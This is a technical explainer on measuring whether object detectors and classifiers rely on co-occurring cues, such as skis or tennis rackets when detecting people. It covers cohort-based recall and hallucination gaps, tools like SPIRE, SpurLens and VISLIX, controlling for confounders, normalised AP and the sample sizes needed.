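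The same documentation limits the test set to 5,000 images. A random sample of 5,000 COCO images would include only one or two that show skis without a person, so a tester would have to find most photographs of unattended skis elsewhere.

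## Choosing cohorts that can answer the question

*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, by Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, presents SPIRE, a method that provides the cohorts Microsoft's comparison lacked. SPIRE sorts test images by whether they contain the target (the object the model should recognise) and whether they contain another object that might act as a cue. This gives four cohorts: images with both objects, only the target, only the other object, and neither.

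The recall gap is how much better the model finds the target when the other object is present than when it is absent. The hallucination gap is how much more often the model wrongly reports the target when the other object is present without it. If *R* is the share of targets the model finds and *F* is its rate of false reports, then

$$\text{recall gap} = R_{\text{both}} - R_{\text{target only}}$$

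$$\text{hallucination gap} = F_{\text{other only}} - F_{\text{neither}}$$

If a model ignores the other object, both gaps should be close to zero, provided the images are otherwise alike.

### The tennis-racket classifier

Plumb and colleagues' main example is an image classifier trained on COCO to predict whether a photograph contains a tennis racket. The racket is the target and the person is the other object, so this model also uses people to find equipment.

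The classifier was right on 86.6% of images with a racket and a person, but on only 41.2% of images with a racket and no person, a recall gap of 45.4 percentage points. The hallucination gap is only 0.5 points, because the classifier was right on 99.5% of images with people but no racket and on 100% of images with neither.

Because the cohorts differ enormously in size, half a point may not be negligible next to 45. The table below applies these accuracies to the number of COCO images in each cohort.

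| Image contains | COCO images | Accuracy | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 3,516 | 86.6% | 471 |
| Racket only | 34 | 41.2% | 20 |
| Person only | 63,292 | 99.5% | 316 |
| Neither | 56,445 | 100% | 0 |

In 316 of the 807 errors (39%), the classifier detects a racket that isn't there in an image of a person. This is close to the share of roughly 40% that Plumb and colleagues report. The classifier also misses the racket in most images that contain a racket but no person, but these account for only 20 errors because such images are rare. A small hallucination gap can therefore cause more errors than a large recall gap if the images it affects are common.

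Most of the photographs behind the 41.2% figure probably came from Google Images. COCO's 2014 validation set has only ten images of rackets without people, and when a cohort was too small, Plumb and colleagues added photographs from Google until it had at least 30. Some of the gap between 41.2% and 86.6% could therefore come from differences between photographs on Google and those in COCO. The gap is too large to be sampling error, because with about 30 images the 95% interval runs from roughly 25% to 60%, and even 60% is far below 86.6%.

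A separate test avoids that problem. Plumb and colleagues covered the people with grey boxes in images that also contained rackets, leaving the rackets visible. This changed the classifier's prediction about the racket 63% of the time. Across all the object pairs they tested, covering the other object changed the prediction only 10% of the time on average. If the classifier was right on 86.6% of the racket images beforehand, changing 63% of its predictions would leave it right on between 24% and 50%. The 41.2% accuracy on the natural photographs is within that range, so the two tests are consistent.

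### Results with person as the target

Plumb and colleagues then searched all of COCO for similar patterns. They considered all of the roughly 2,700 pairs of a target and another object that appeared together in at least 25 training images. For 29 pairs, removing the other object changed the model's answer about the target at least 40% of the time. Their main results list nine of the 29. "Person" is never the target in these nine, but it is the other object in four, where the targets are toothbrush, frisbee, tie and tennis racket.

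Unlike Singh and colleagues' ranking, this search could have included the combination "person, because of skis", since skis and people appear together in far more than 25 training images. The combination isn't among the nine published examples, but that is weak evidence that the search didn't find it, because it could be among the other 20 patterns.

The 40% cutoff would also miss most forms of reliance that matter for a person detector. A classifier would reach it only if removing just the skis, with the skier's body still in view, made it stop reporting a person in 40% of the images. A detector might need the skis to find one distant skier in an image where a classifier would still correctly answer "person" because someone else was standing nearby.

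### The same photographs, with the roles reversed

The four groups of photographs used for rackets can also test a person detector, but two of them change roles.

| Image contains | COCO images | Role when the target is a racket | Role when the target is a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 3,516 | Both | Both |
| Racket only | 34 | Target only | Other object only |
| Person only | 63,292 | Other object only | Target only |
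| Neither | 56,445 | Neither | Neither |

With only 34 photographs of rackets without people, there is a limit to how precisely we can measure the recall gap for a racket model or the hallucination gap for a person detector. The person detector's recall gap is easy to measure because COCO has tens of thousands of photographs of people without rackets.

A classifier gives one answer per image, but a detector may find only three of the four people in an image. Recall should count labelled people, and the tester should sort people as well as images into cohorts. One workable rule is to count a person as "with skis" if a labelled pair of skis touches or overlaps the person's box, and as "without skis" if the image contains no skis.

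This leaves out bystanders, such as someone drinking coffee ten metres from another person's skis. They are worth reporting separately. If skis raise every "person" score in the image, which a presence token could cause, the detector should find bystanders more easily too. If the detector only uses skis under a person's feet, other people's skis should not help it find bystanders.

False person detections are simplest to count in images that contain no people. Every "person" box above the confidence threshold is then false, so the tester doesn't need to calculate IoU. Dividing the number of boxes by the number of images gives false detections per image. Images with people are better left out of this count, because an unmatched box in them might be a duplicate, a badly placed box on a real person, or a correct box on someone the annotators missed.

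### A filled-in example

The numbers below are invented. They describe a person detector tested on snow scenes at a confidence threshold of 0.5.

| Cohort | Images | Labelled people | People found | Recall | False people | False people per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with skis | 400 | 1,000 | 920 | 92% | Not counted | Not counted |
| People without skis | 400 | 800 | 704 | 88% | Not counted | Not counted |
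| Skis, no people | 200 | 0 | None to find | None | 36 | 0.18 |
| Neither | 400 | 0 | None to find | None | 12 | 0.03 |

The 92% recall includes any help the detector gets from the skis, so it can't show how well the detector recognises bodies. The 88% recall in the second cohort is a better measure of that, although the detector could still be using snow, goggles or ski lifts. The tester should also check whether the 96 people the detector missed in that cohort were hard to see or in full view.

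The 0.03 in the bottom row is the rate at which the detector mistakes trees, rocks and lift pylons for people. At that rate, it would report about six false people in 200 images even if the skis had no effect. It reported 36, so about 30 are due to the skis or to something that tends to appear with them. That makes the hallucination gap 30/200, or 0.15 false people per image.

The positions of those 36 boxes can narrow down the cause. Tall boxes directly above skis lying in the snow would suggest that the detector has learned where a skier's body usually is relative to the skis. Boxes around jackets hanging on a ski rack would suggest that it mistakes clothing for people, and it might do the same in a shop with no skis.

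Other combinations of gaps lead to other readings.

| Recall gap | Hallucination gap | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Near zero | No sign that the detector uses skis at this threshold |
| Positive | Near zero | Skis help it find people but don't produce false ones, or the people without skis are harder to see |
| Near zero | Positive | The body is enough when there is one, but skis alone can trigger a false person |
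| Positive | Positive | Skis probably raise the "person" score whether or not anyone is there |
| Negative | Any | The people with skis are harder to see for some other reason, such as distance |

The gaps also depend on the confidence threshold. If unattended skis tend to produce "person" boxes with scores between 0.5 and 0.6, raising the threshold to 0.7 would remove most of those boxes and nearly close the hallucination gap without changing the detector. Plumb and colleagues therefore vary the threshold, plot the absolute value of the gap against recall, and take the area under the curve. The absolute value hides the gap's direction, so for a person detector it is better to keep the sign, and to report the gap at the threshold in use and at a few others.

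Rates for separate cohorts are also useful because a tester can combine them in whatever proportions the detector will meet:

$$\text{false people per empty image} = s\,F_{\text{skis only}} + (1 - s)\,F_{\text{neither}}$$

Here *s* is the fraction of person-free images that contain skis. It is tiny in COCO, where 38 images contain skis but no people and 56,441 contain neither. If the invented rates held throughout the dataset, the detector would report about seven false people in the first group and about 1,700 in the second, so the problem would not be noticeable in an overall score. But if a camera watched a ski-storage room at night, every image would contain skis, and the detector would report 180 false people per 1,000 images.

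### Finding enough photographs

Few object pairs in COCO fill all four cohorts. Plumb and colleagues found only 13 with at least 100 test images in each.

The minimum of 30 images per cohort was enough to reveal a 45-point recall gap, but it is too low for measuring false detections of people. If a detector reports nobody in 30 photographs of unattended skis, the 95% interval for the share of such images with a false detection still extends to nearly 12%. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take 367 such photographs with no false detections.

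A tester who needs more photographs could start with two existing datasets, UnRel and SpatialSense. Plumb and colleagues describe both as designed to show objects in unusual contexts, and used them to check whether their retrained classifier also did better outside COCO. The tester would still need to count the photographs that show sports equipment without a person.

An image search will find more, but many results for "tennis racket" are likely to be product photographs on a white background. A detector could easily report no person in those and still report one when a racket is lying on a court. Taking new photographs gives more control. For skis, the set should include pairs lying flat and side by side in the snow, and skis on racks, against walls and on car roofs. Photographing each place again without the skis provides images for the "neither" cohort with nearly the same background.

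Using the person detector being tested to select images without people would spoil the test, because it would discard exactly the photographs in which skis make the detector report a person who isn't there. A different detector could have the same shortcut and discard many of them too. In a related study, *Seeing What's Not There*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using the dataset's labels to determine whether the target was present, because they suspected that detectors had shortcuts of their own.

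### Checking what the labels leave out

Annotators can also miss people, such as when only a hand shows at the edge of a photograph of a racket. If the detector draws a "person" box around the hand, the evaluation counts a false person even though the detector was right. Four such photographs among COCO's 34 images with a racket but no labeled person would raise the apparent rate by 0.12 false people per image. This error also tends to inflate the hallucination gap, because an unlabeled hand is more likely beside a racket than in an empty landscape.

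Hosseini and colleagues had the same problem with other classes. They dropped keyboards, dining tables and sports balls from their COCO hallucination results because these objects often appear in the images without labels.

Before running the test, the tester should look through every image in the two cohorts without people and remove any that shows part of a person. Checking only the images where the detector reports a person would be quicker, but it would leave in images where the detector missed a person, and the test would wrongly count those as correct. The tester should also decide in advance how to treat reflections, posters, statues and mannequins. A "person" box on a poster of a skier may be unwanted, but it is not evidence that the detector relies on skis.

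COCO's annotators marked some crowds as a single region instead of outlining each person. Counting that region as one labelled person would make its recall meaningless, because a detector might correctly find 30 people in it and match none of them to the label. Standard COCO evaluation ignores boxes that fall in such regions, and a cohort test should do the same. An image with such a region still contains people, so it doesn't belong in either of the empty cohorts.

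Missing ski labels matter less, but they shrink the measured recall gap. If a quarter of the people in the "without skis" cohort have skis that nobody labelled, perhaps because snow covers them, those people belong in the other cohort. A true gap of 4 points would appear as about 3.

### Ranking photographs by a possible cue

When the tester doesn't already know which object to suspect, counts of how often objects appear together can reasonably suggest candidates, but they don't reliably predict what a model learns. Plumb and colleagues varied how often two objects appeared together in small training sets. For five of 13 pairs, the model lost little or no accuracy on balanced test images, even as the correlation between the objects in training became nearly perfect. Conversely, their COCO classifier relied on people to recognise toothbrushes, although people are no more common in photographs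 of toothbrushes than in COCO generally.

Hosseini and colleagues developed a tool called SpurLens that searches for cues more widely. They tested chat models that accept images, not detectors, by asking whether an object was present. SpurLens works in five steps:

1. GPT-4, a language model, suggests 32 objects or background features that often appear with the target, and further questions remove unsuitable ones, such as parts of the target itself.
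2. OWLv2, a detector that searches for objects named in words, looks for each suggested cue in every image.
3. SpurLens ranks the images by OWLv2's highest confidence score for that cue.
4. The model under test answers questions about the images at the top and bottom of the ranking, 100 from each end for most of the COCO tests.
5. SpurLens calculates the gap between the two groups and selects the cue with the largest gap.

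Ranking images that contain the target gives a recall gap, and ranking images without it gives a hallucination gap. The cues don't have to be labelled classes, so the tool can test cues such as a tennis court or a ski slope as easily as skis.

OWLv2 makes mistakes, so Hosseini and colleagues inspected the top and bottom images for each cue and discarded cues that it couldn't identify reliably. When they asked for "liana", a type of vine, it marked women, apparently treating the word as a name. When they asked for "referee", it sometimes marked the players. Mistakes like these would be especially harmful in a test of a person detector, because the comparison would be invalid if OWLv2 marked people when asked for another object.

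Another problem is that some cues will show a gap by chance, and selecting the largest gap favours them. Hosseini and colleagues measured this effect by ranking the images at random 16 times, keeping the largest gap, and averaging the result over repeated trials. The table shows how often the models recognised objects that were present in COCO images.

| Model | With the cue | Without it | Gap in points | Largest gap from 16 random rankings |
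|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 94.5% | 81.5% | 12.9 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.2 | 94.8% | 82.0% | 12.9 | 8.6 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.3% | 81.5% | 13.7 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.6% | 69.7% | 17.9 | 10.6 |

Random rankings produced about 60% to 67% of the gap that SpurLens found. This is roughly what chance predicts. Suppose a model recognises 80% of targets whatever else is in the image. The difference between two random groups of 100 images then has a standard deviation of

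$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} \approx 0.057$$

or 5.7 points. The largest of 16 such differences is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above zero, or 10 points. The real cues still exceed the random rankings for all four models, but the headline gaps overstate the effect. A tester can avoid most of this inflation by choosing the cue on half of the images and measuring the gap on the other half.

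The cue with the largest gap needs a controlled test before it can be treated as an explanation. For tennis rackets, that cue was the court in all four models. Photographs of rackets without people were probably taken off court more often, so some of the racket classifier's 45-point gap may come from the missing court rather than the missing player. For skis, the cue with the largest gap was gloves in three models and poles in the fourth. Gloves are easiest to see when a skier is close to the camera, which also makes the skis look larger, so the gap for gloves may partly reflect the size of the skis.

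Hosseini and colleagues left out COCO's "person" class, so their results don't cover people. They thought strong cues would be very hard to find in such a broad class, and testing its many images would have been expensive. The procedure would still work for a person detector if the tester searched for cues within one activity at a time, such as skiing or cycling, and measured recall and false person detections per image instead of asking questions.

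### Starting from the detector's errors

The opposite approach is to collect a detector's mistakes and look for what they have in common. In *VISLIX*, Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025) did this for a person detector they trained on images from the PASCAL dataset using Fast R-CNN, the predecessor of Faster R-CNN. On their validation images, the detector produced 3,217 correct boxes and 2,066 incorrect ones, and missed 808 people, giving a precision of 61% and a recall of 80%.

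For each result, VISLIX crops the image around the box and takes a second crop twice as large to capture the surroundings. An image model turns each crop into a list of numbers, so that similar crops get similar numbers. VISLIX then groups false detections and missed people with similar numbers. It adds similar correct detections to each group, or slice, to estimate precision and recall. Language and vision-language models write a short explanation of each slice.

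VISLIX found 24 slices for the person detector, but an expert trying out the tool found another that may be the most useful for this question. He noticed a dense cluster of errors that the algorithm had not marked as a slice, and many of its images showed people with horses. He saved the cluster as a new slice, on which the detector's precision was 0.32, about half its overall precision.

This could mean that horses lead the detector to report riders who aren't there. However, the explanation VISLIX generated was that the detector mistook the heads and legs of horses for people, or that they hid part of a rider. A poorly placed box on a real rider would also count as a false detection. The precision of 0.32 also isn't an estimate for horse photographs in general, because the expert drew the slice around a cluster of errors. When Yan and colleagues later recalculated the figures using all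 the people in each slice's images, what appears to be the horse slice had a precision of 0.42.

Yan and colleagues trained and tested their detector only on images that contained at least one person, so their data could not settle whether it relied on the person or on other objects in the scene. For example, neither the test nor this training included photographs of horses without people. The lack of such photographs in training may have made the detector more likely to associate horses with riders, but they did not measure this.

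The written explanations need similar care. Yan and colleagues print all 24 for the person detector in their supplement. The slices include people with bicycles, on boats, at dining tables and beside dogs, and most explanations attribute the errors to people's bodies being hidden or to objects that resemble people. Four attribute false detections to a "spurious correlation". However, the language model's instructions suggested that phrase as a possible cause of false detections, but not of missed people. The language model also used the phrase for objects that merely look like a person, which is a different problem from relying on what usually appears near people. Across the whole study, experts agreed with 65% of the explanations they rated and disagreed with 14%.

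VISLIX can also miss cues far from the person. For a skier 20 pixels high, the larger crop would be only 40 pixels high and might show little beyond the skis and a patch of snow.

The horse slice is still worth following up, and four cohorts could test it: riders on horses, people in similar fields without horses, horses with nobody near them, and empty fields. The third cohort should include saddled horses, since a saddle and stirrups might be stronger cues for a rider than the horse itself.

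## Comparing cohorts fairly

A recall gap between people with and without skis may have nothing to do with the skis. A hypothetical detector that ignores everything outside the person's body might find 90% of people who are large in the image and 50% of people who are small. Tennis players often fill more of the frame than skiers, so 80% of the tennis players in the test might be large, compared with 30% of the skiers.

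| | Tennis players | Skiers |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are large | 80% | 30% |
| Recall on large people | 90% | 90% |
| Recall on small people | 50% | 50% |
| Overall recall | 82% | 62% |

Overall recall is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% for the tennis players and 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 50% = 62% for the skiers. Both cohorts have the same recall within each size group, but a tester who looked only at the last row might conclude that rackets help the detector find people. Size is a confounder here, a property that differs between the cohorts and itself affects detection.

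A confounder can also hide a real effect. Suppose that skis raise recall on small skiers from 50% to 70% and make no difference to recall on large ones. Overall recall for skiers is then 76%, still six points below recall for tennis players. Someone comparing only the overall figures could wrongly conclude that skis don't help.

### Which differences matter

In 2012, Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai, in *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors*, examined why two kinds of detector missed objects in PASCAL photographs. Size was the best single predictor. Roughly half of the missed objects were among the smallest 30% of their category, and the detectors missed nearly all of the smallest 10%. But size accounted for only 20% of the uncertainty about whether a detector would find an object, so two cohorts with the same mix of sizes can still differ for other reasons. (This part of the study covered seven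 categories, such as cats and chairs, and left out people.)

Skiers may differ from people without skis in several other ways.

| Property | How skiers might differ | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Size | They are often far down a slope | Height of the labelled box in pixels |
| Occlusion | Deep snow covers their feet and shins | Share of the body that is visible |
| Pose | They crouch, with bent knees and elbows | Standing, crouching, sitting or lying |
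| Crowding | Lift queues pack them together | Number of other people's boxes that overlap theirs |
| Light | Snow is bright and can turn them into silhouettes | Brightness of the image and of the person |
| Motion blur | They move fast | Sharpness inside the box |

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) measured how occlusion and pose affect person detection, using eight detectors and 34,720 street images from European cities. Annotators had marked the joints of the 194,909 pedestrians in these images as visible or hidden. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of pedestrians on average. The miss rate was 21.1 percentage points higher when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden than when it was visible. The difference was 12.2 points for joints in the arms and shoulders, and 4.7 points for the eyes, ears and nose. A small version of YOLOv12 trained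 on COCO was more sensitive, with a difference of about 33 points for a hidden ankle. Snow over a skier's feet could therefore make detection considerably less likely. However, people with hidden ankles also tend to be in crowds or behind cars, which may explain part of these differences.

Pose would probably make skiers easier to detect. The detectors missed pedestrians with straight, closed legs 6.8 points more often than those with bent knees or legs apart, and pedestrians with straight elbows 4.9 points more often than those with a bent elbow. A skier with bent knees, and elbows bent to hold the poles, has both advantages even if the skis don't affect detection.

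The elbow result is hard to interpret, however. Khoshkdahan and colleagues note that people often bend their elbows to hold a phone, carry things or push a cart. The detectors may respond to the bent arm or to the object, and the comparison can't separate the two. Anyone studying tennis rackets has the same problem, because an arm holding a racket usually has a distinctive pose.

To check whether size explained the gaps, Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the analysis on pedestrians taller than 110 pixels, about half of the total. Every gap kept its direction, and the average gaps for pose changed by less than 1.5 points. Size is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but pedestrians above 110 pixels still vary widely in height. Comparing people of nearly equal pixel height would be a stronger check.

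Some recent audits don't separate obvious confounders. *InsightBoard* (Chen and Grant, 2026) presents a dashboard for monitoring a model during training and uses it on a detector for driving scenes. It reports an AP of 94.8% for men in daylight and 59.3% for women at night, and describes the difference as a gap between genders and environments. Since gender and time of day both change, the difference could come from either one. Adding men at night and women in daylight would separate the two, though the sizes of the pedestrians would still need checking. The same caution applies to any grouping of real photographs by context, including the one in *ContextShift*.

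The images used to measure the hallucination gap contain no people, so the confounders are properties of the scene. Photographs of unattended skis may contain more jackets, poles and clutter than photographs of empty slopes, and any of these could cause the detector to report a person who isn't there. Photographing the same places with and without the skis controls for these differences.

### Why AP shifts with the number of people

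AP adds another difficulty. As with Singh and colleagues' test sets, it depends partly on how many correct answers each cohort contains. At a given confidence threshold, let *R* be recall, *N* the number of labelled people and *F* the number of incorrect boxes. The detector finds *R* × *N* people, so precision is

$$P = \frac{R \cdot N}{R \cdot N + F}$$

Suppose a set of photographs contains 1,000 adults and 200 children. The detector finds 80% of each group and draws 100 boxes where there is no one. Those boxes can't be assigned to either group, so they count as false positives for both. Precision is 800/900, or 0.89, for adults and 160/260, or 0.62, for children. AP would be lower for children too, although the detector finds them just as often.

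Hoiem and colleagues proposed normalised precision, which replaces the actual number of labelled objects with the same constant for every group:

$$P_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R \cdot N_0}{R \cdot N_0 + F}$$

With *N*₀ set to 600, precision is 480/580, or 0.83, for both adults and children. The normalised values depend on *N*₀, so figures from studies that use different constants are not comparable.

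Normalising AP can reverse which class appears easier to detect. PASCAL's 2007 test set has 4,528 people but only 244 cows. One detector had an AP of 0.410 for people and 0.214 for cows. After normalisation, the figures were 0.214 for people and 0.311 for cows.

Normalisation works here because the groups share the same images. Cohorts such as "person with skis" and "person without skis" come from different images, so the number of incorrect boxes also depends on how many images each cohort has. Suppose one cohort has 400 images, 1,000 people and 100 incorrect boxes, while another has 80 images, 200 people and 20 incorrect boxes. With 80% recall, ordinary precision is 0.89 in both. If the tester sets the number of people to 600 in both cohorts but leaves the incorrect boxes unchanged, precision becomes 0.83 in the first and 0.96 in the second, a gap created by the correction. Also scaling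 the incorrect boxes to a common 240 images gives 60 in each cohort and brings precision back to 0.89 in both.

Even then, *F* includes duplicate and badly placed boxes on real people as well as false persons. Hoiem and colleagues found that these duplicates and badly placed boxes made up 50% of the most confident incorrect "person" boxes from one detector and 56% from another. Crowded photographs offer more chances for such errors. Recall and false persons per image therefore remain the better measures, and normalised AP is useful mainly for comparing results with studies that report only AP.

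### Ranking and controlling for confounders

*ICON2* (Sudhakar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to identify confounders that might explain a gap between cohorts and then test them. It requires only a labelled test set and no retraining of the detector. The paper examines whether detection in driving scenes varies with neighbourhood income. In a test of whether a person detector relies on skis, the presence of skis would replace income as the variable that separates the cohorts.

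Their images came from BDD100K, a dataset of 100,000 images recorded from cars. They took the images from New York City, looked up the median income of the area where each was recorded, and divided them into low, middle and high-income groups. A Faster R-CNN detector trained on BDD100K had a pedestrian AP of 38.6, 37.3 and 29.7 in the three groups, with a standard deviation of 4.80 points.

The procedure has five steps:

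1. Compute AP for each value of a possible confounder, with all incomes together. For occlusion, AP was 20.5 for partly hidden pedestrians and 43.4 for fully visible ones.
2. Measure how common each value is in each group. The share of pedestrians who were partly hidden was 48.6% in the low-income group, 57.7% in the middle group and 61.9% in the high-income group.
3. Combine the two into a proxy AP for each group, which estimates what AP would be if only this confounder mattered.
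4. Calculate the spread of the proxy AP across the groups, and rank the confounders by it.
5. Compare the groups again within each value of the highest-ranked confounders, and see whether the original spread shrinks.

For a group *a* and a confounder with values *e*, the proxy is

$$\text{proxy AP}_a = \sum_e P(e \mid a)\,\mathrm{AP}_e$$

In the low-income group, this gives 0.486 × 20.5 + 0.514 × 43.4 = 32.3. The calculation for tennis players and skiers at the start of this section has the same form, but uses recall instead of AP. In that example, the proxy reproduced the whole 20-point gap, as it should when only size affects recall.

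A confounder ranks high only if it both affects detection and differs between the groups. Size strongly affects pedestrian AP, which was 13.5 for small pedestrians and 48.7 for large ones. But small pedestrians made up 48% to 50% of every income group, so size could explain almost none of the gap between groups.

| Possible confounder | Spread of proxy AP | Average spread after controlling for it |
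|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1.27 | 4.45 |
| Size | 0.21 | 5.89 |
| Weather | 0.17 | 4.59 |
| City street or elsewhere | 0.02 | 4.85 |
| Time of day | 0.01 | 5.42 |

Occlusion ranked first, but controlling for it reduced the spread only from 4.80 to 4.45. The separate results for hidden and visible pedestrians show why the reduction was small.

| Pedestrians | Low income | Middle income | High income |
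|---|---|---|---|
| All | 38.6 | 37.3 | 29.7 |
| Partly hidden | 24.8 | 25.1 | 17.4 |
| Fully visible | 44.7 | 46.3 | 37.8 |

AP is lowest in the high-income group in every row. The AP difference between the low- and high-income groups falls from 8.9 points to 7.4 for partly hidden pedestrians and 6.9 for visible ones, so most of it remains.

The same procedure worked better for cars. Controlling for size reduced the spread in their AP from 2.38 to 1.20, because more cars appeared small in images from low-income areas. For trucks, it reduced the spread from 1.90 to 1.02.

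The rise to 5.89 for pedestrian size probably comes from the use of AP, since the groups had nearly the same mix of sizes. The AP values for small, medium and large pedestrians average about 28 when weighted by how common each size is, while AP for all pedestrians together is 34.4. The spread within size groups is therefore on a different scale from the original spread, and a rise does not necessarily mean that size had masked a larger gap. Recall avoids this problem because, if two cohorts have the same mix of sizes, their overall recall gap equals the weighted average of the gaps within the size groups.

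### What an unexplained gap means

After controlling for occlusion, 4.45 points of the difference remain, so occlusion, as BDD100K labels it, does not explain most of it. This does not show that the detector responds to income or anything associated with it, because the label records only whether a pedestrian is hidden, not how much. A pedestrian with one hidden foot counts the same as one with only the head in view. If pedestrians in high-income areas were more heavily hidden, the comparison within the "partly hidden" group would still be unfair.

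Sudhakar and colleagues may have missed some confounders. They list crowding and contrast among the known causes of poor detection, but neither is among the five properties they tested. Crowding is a plausible confounder for pedestrians in the richer parts of New York. The researchers also controlled for only one property at a time, because BDD100K had too few examples of each combination of properties to compute a reliable AP.

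The way they normalised AP may also contribute. Their formula uses the same number of people for every income group but each group's own count of incorrect boxes, so a group with more images would get a lower AP for that reason alone. They describe the income groups as equally sized, but several classes had very few labelled objects in the two lower groups. The normalisation can't be the main effect for every class, because AP for cars was highest in the high-income group.

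If a detector's results with and without skis still differ after these checks, it is more plausible that the detector relies on skis. Snow, clothing or an unrecorded difference in pose could still cause the gap, so the tester should describe it as a gap that the measured differences don't explain.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, analysed when a measured property can explain a difference in performance between groups. They point out that even the best possible model usually performs differently across groups whose data differ, so a raw comparison shouldn't require equal recall. But controlling for the difference in the data can also make a poor model look acceptable. In the example with skiers and tennis players, the gap vanishes within each size group whether 50% is the best recall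 any detector could achieve on small people or the result of training on too few of them. The controlled comparison rules out the skis as the cause of the gap in both cases, but in the second case the detector still has a fault that affects skiers most.

The tester should not control for some properties, such as the detector's confidence score. If the tester compares only people with the same score, the gap between people with and without skis will disappear even when the detector relies heavily on skis, because the score already includes any help from them. Measures of how visible a person is should come from the labels or a human judge, because a detector's estimate could depend on the skis.

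### Several confounders at once

Dividing people by three sizes, two levels of occlusion, two levels of crowding and two kinds of light gives 24 combinations. A cohort of 900 people would average fewer than 38 per combination, and some combinations would be empty. Reweighting, matching and regression use the data more efficiently.

Reweighting changes how much each person counts so that two cohorts have the same mix. To make the tennis players resemble the skiers, each large player gets a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and each small player a weight of 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. The players' weighted recall is then 62%, the same as the skiers'. The weighted estimate is less precise because the few small players now determine most of it. A sample of 1,000 players would give about the same precision as 390 players with equal weights.

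Pfohl and colleagues use a version of this method that reweights the whole population to resemble one group. They tried it on US census data with models that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 or had public health insurance. The measured characteristics explained the differences between racial and ethnic groups better for income than for insurance. Although the data were tables rather than images, the method needs only a list of outcomes and properties, which a detector test can supply.

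Matching pairs each person in one cohort with the most similar person in the other. Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, tested this on street scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator that draws pedestrians from a fixed set of digital characters. Their model labelled every pixel of an image instead of drawing boxes, and they scored each pedestrian by IoU. Characters 9 and 23 scored worst. To find out whether the characters themselves caused the low scores, they matched pedestrians of these two characters with pedestrians of the four best-scoring characters by distance, visibility, pixel count, box area and horizontal position. They discarded pairs that were too dissimilar.

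| Compared with | Gap for character 9 | After matching | Gap for character 23 | After matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character 4 | 0.163 | 0.009 | 0.183 | 0.222 |
| Character 8 | 0.156 | 0.051 | 0.176 | 0.238 |
| Character 24 | 0.174 | 0.023 | 0.193 | 0.221 |
| Character 26 | 0.183 | −0.027 | 0.203 | 0.240 |

The raw gaps for characters 9 and 23 were similar in size, but matching removed most of the gap for character 9, which had mainly appeared in difficult positions. The gap for character 23 grew slightly, so something about its appearance probably made it harder for the model to detect.

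When Gannamaneni and colleagues matched character 9 with character 4, the matched pedestrians of character 4 had an average IoU of 0.41, while the unmatched ones averaged 0.60. Examining the unmatched pedestrians could reveal what made character 4 easier. Gannamaneni and colleagues excluded pedestrians that the model had missed completely, but a recall test must keep them.

A skier and a bystander in the same photograph are a natural match because they share the same light, weather and camera, though they may differ in distance and pose. Comparing them would also miss any effect that skis have on the whole image, such as one through a presence token.

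Regression estimates the effect of skis while allowing for other properties. A logistic regression is a natural choice when the outcome is whether the detector found the person. If *p* is the probability of detection, a simple version is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{skis} + \beta_2\,\log(\text{height}) + \beta_3\,\text{visible share}$$

Here "skis" is 1 for people with skis and 0 for people without. An estimated *β*₁ of 0.5 would mean that skis multiply the odds of detection by about 1.65 for people of the same height and visibility. This would raise a 50% chance of detection to 62%, and a 90% chance to 94%. Skis are likely to matter most for people who are hard to see, so the tester should also include the product of skis and height, which lets the effect of skis vary with height.

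All three methods need people with and without skis who are otherwise similar. If everyone with skis stands in snow and everyone without stands on grass, no calculation can separate the effect of the skis from the effect of the snow. Pfohl and colleagues show that when measured properties almost completely identify the group, controlling for them appears to explain any difference, whatever its cause. Regression is especially risky because it will still produce a number by extrapolating. Matching makes the problem visible because it leaves many people unmatched. Collecting photographs of people in snow without skis would fix the problem.

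### How many people the test needs

Chance can also produce a gap, and small samples make this likely. To tell a recall of *p*₁ from a recall of *p*₂, the number of people needed in each cohort is roughly

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a nonexistent difference to 5%. The 0.84 sets the power, which is the chance of detecting the difference when it is real, to 80%.

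| Recall in the two cohorts | People needed in each |
|---|---|
| 80% and 90% | About 200 |
| 80% and 85% | About 900 |
| 80% and 82% | About 6,000 |

Microsoft's 44 test images and COCO's held-out images both fall far short of this. COCO's 2017 training set contains all but 5,000 of the labelled images. A random 5,000 would include about 130 with both skis and people, and those would need to average about seven skiers each to reach 900.

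The formula assumes that each person is an independent test of the detector, which is rarely true of people in the same photograph. If the photograph is dark or blurred, the detector may miss them all. When each image contains *m* people and the correlation between their outcomes is *ρ*, the required number grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With five people per image and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2. This raises the required sample from 900 people to about 2,000 per cohort, or roughly 400 images.

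In practice, the tester can let the data show how much people in the same image resemble one another, by resampling whole images:

1. From each cohort, draw as many images as it contains, at random and with replacement, so that some images appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep every labelled person in each drawn image, and recalculate the recall gap, including any reweighting.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
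4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

If an image contains people from both cohorts, such as a skier and a bystander, the tester should include it in both or exclude it from both. Photographs from the same burst or video are nearly identical, so the tester should draw the whole series as one unit.

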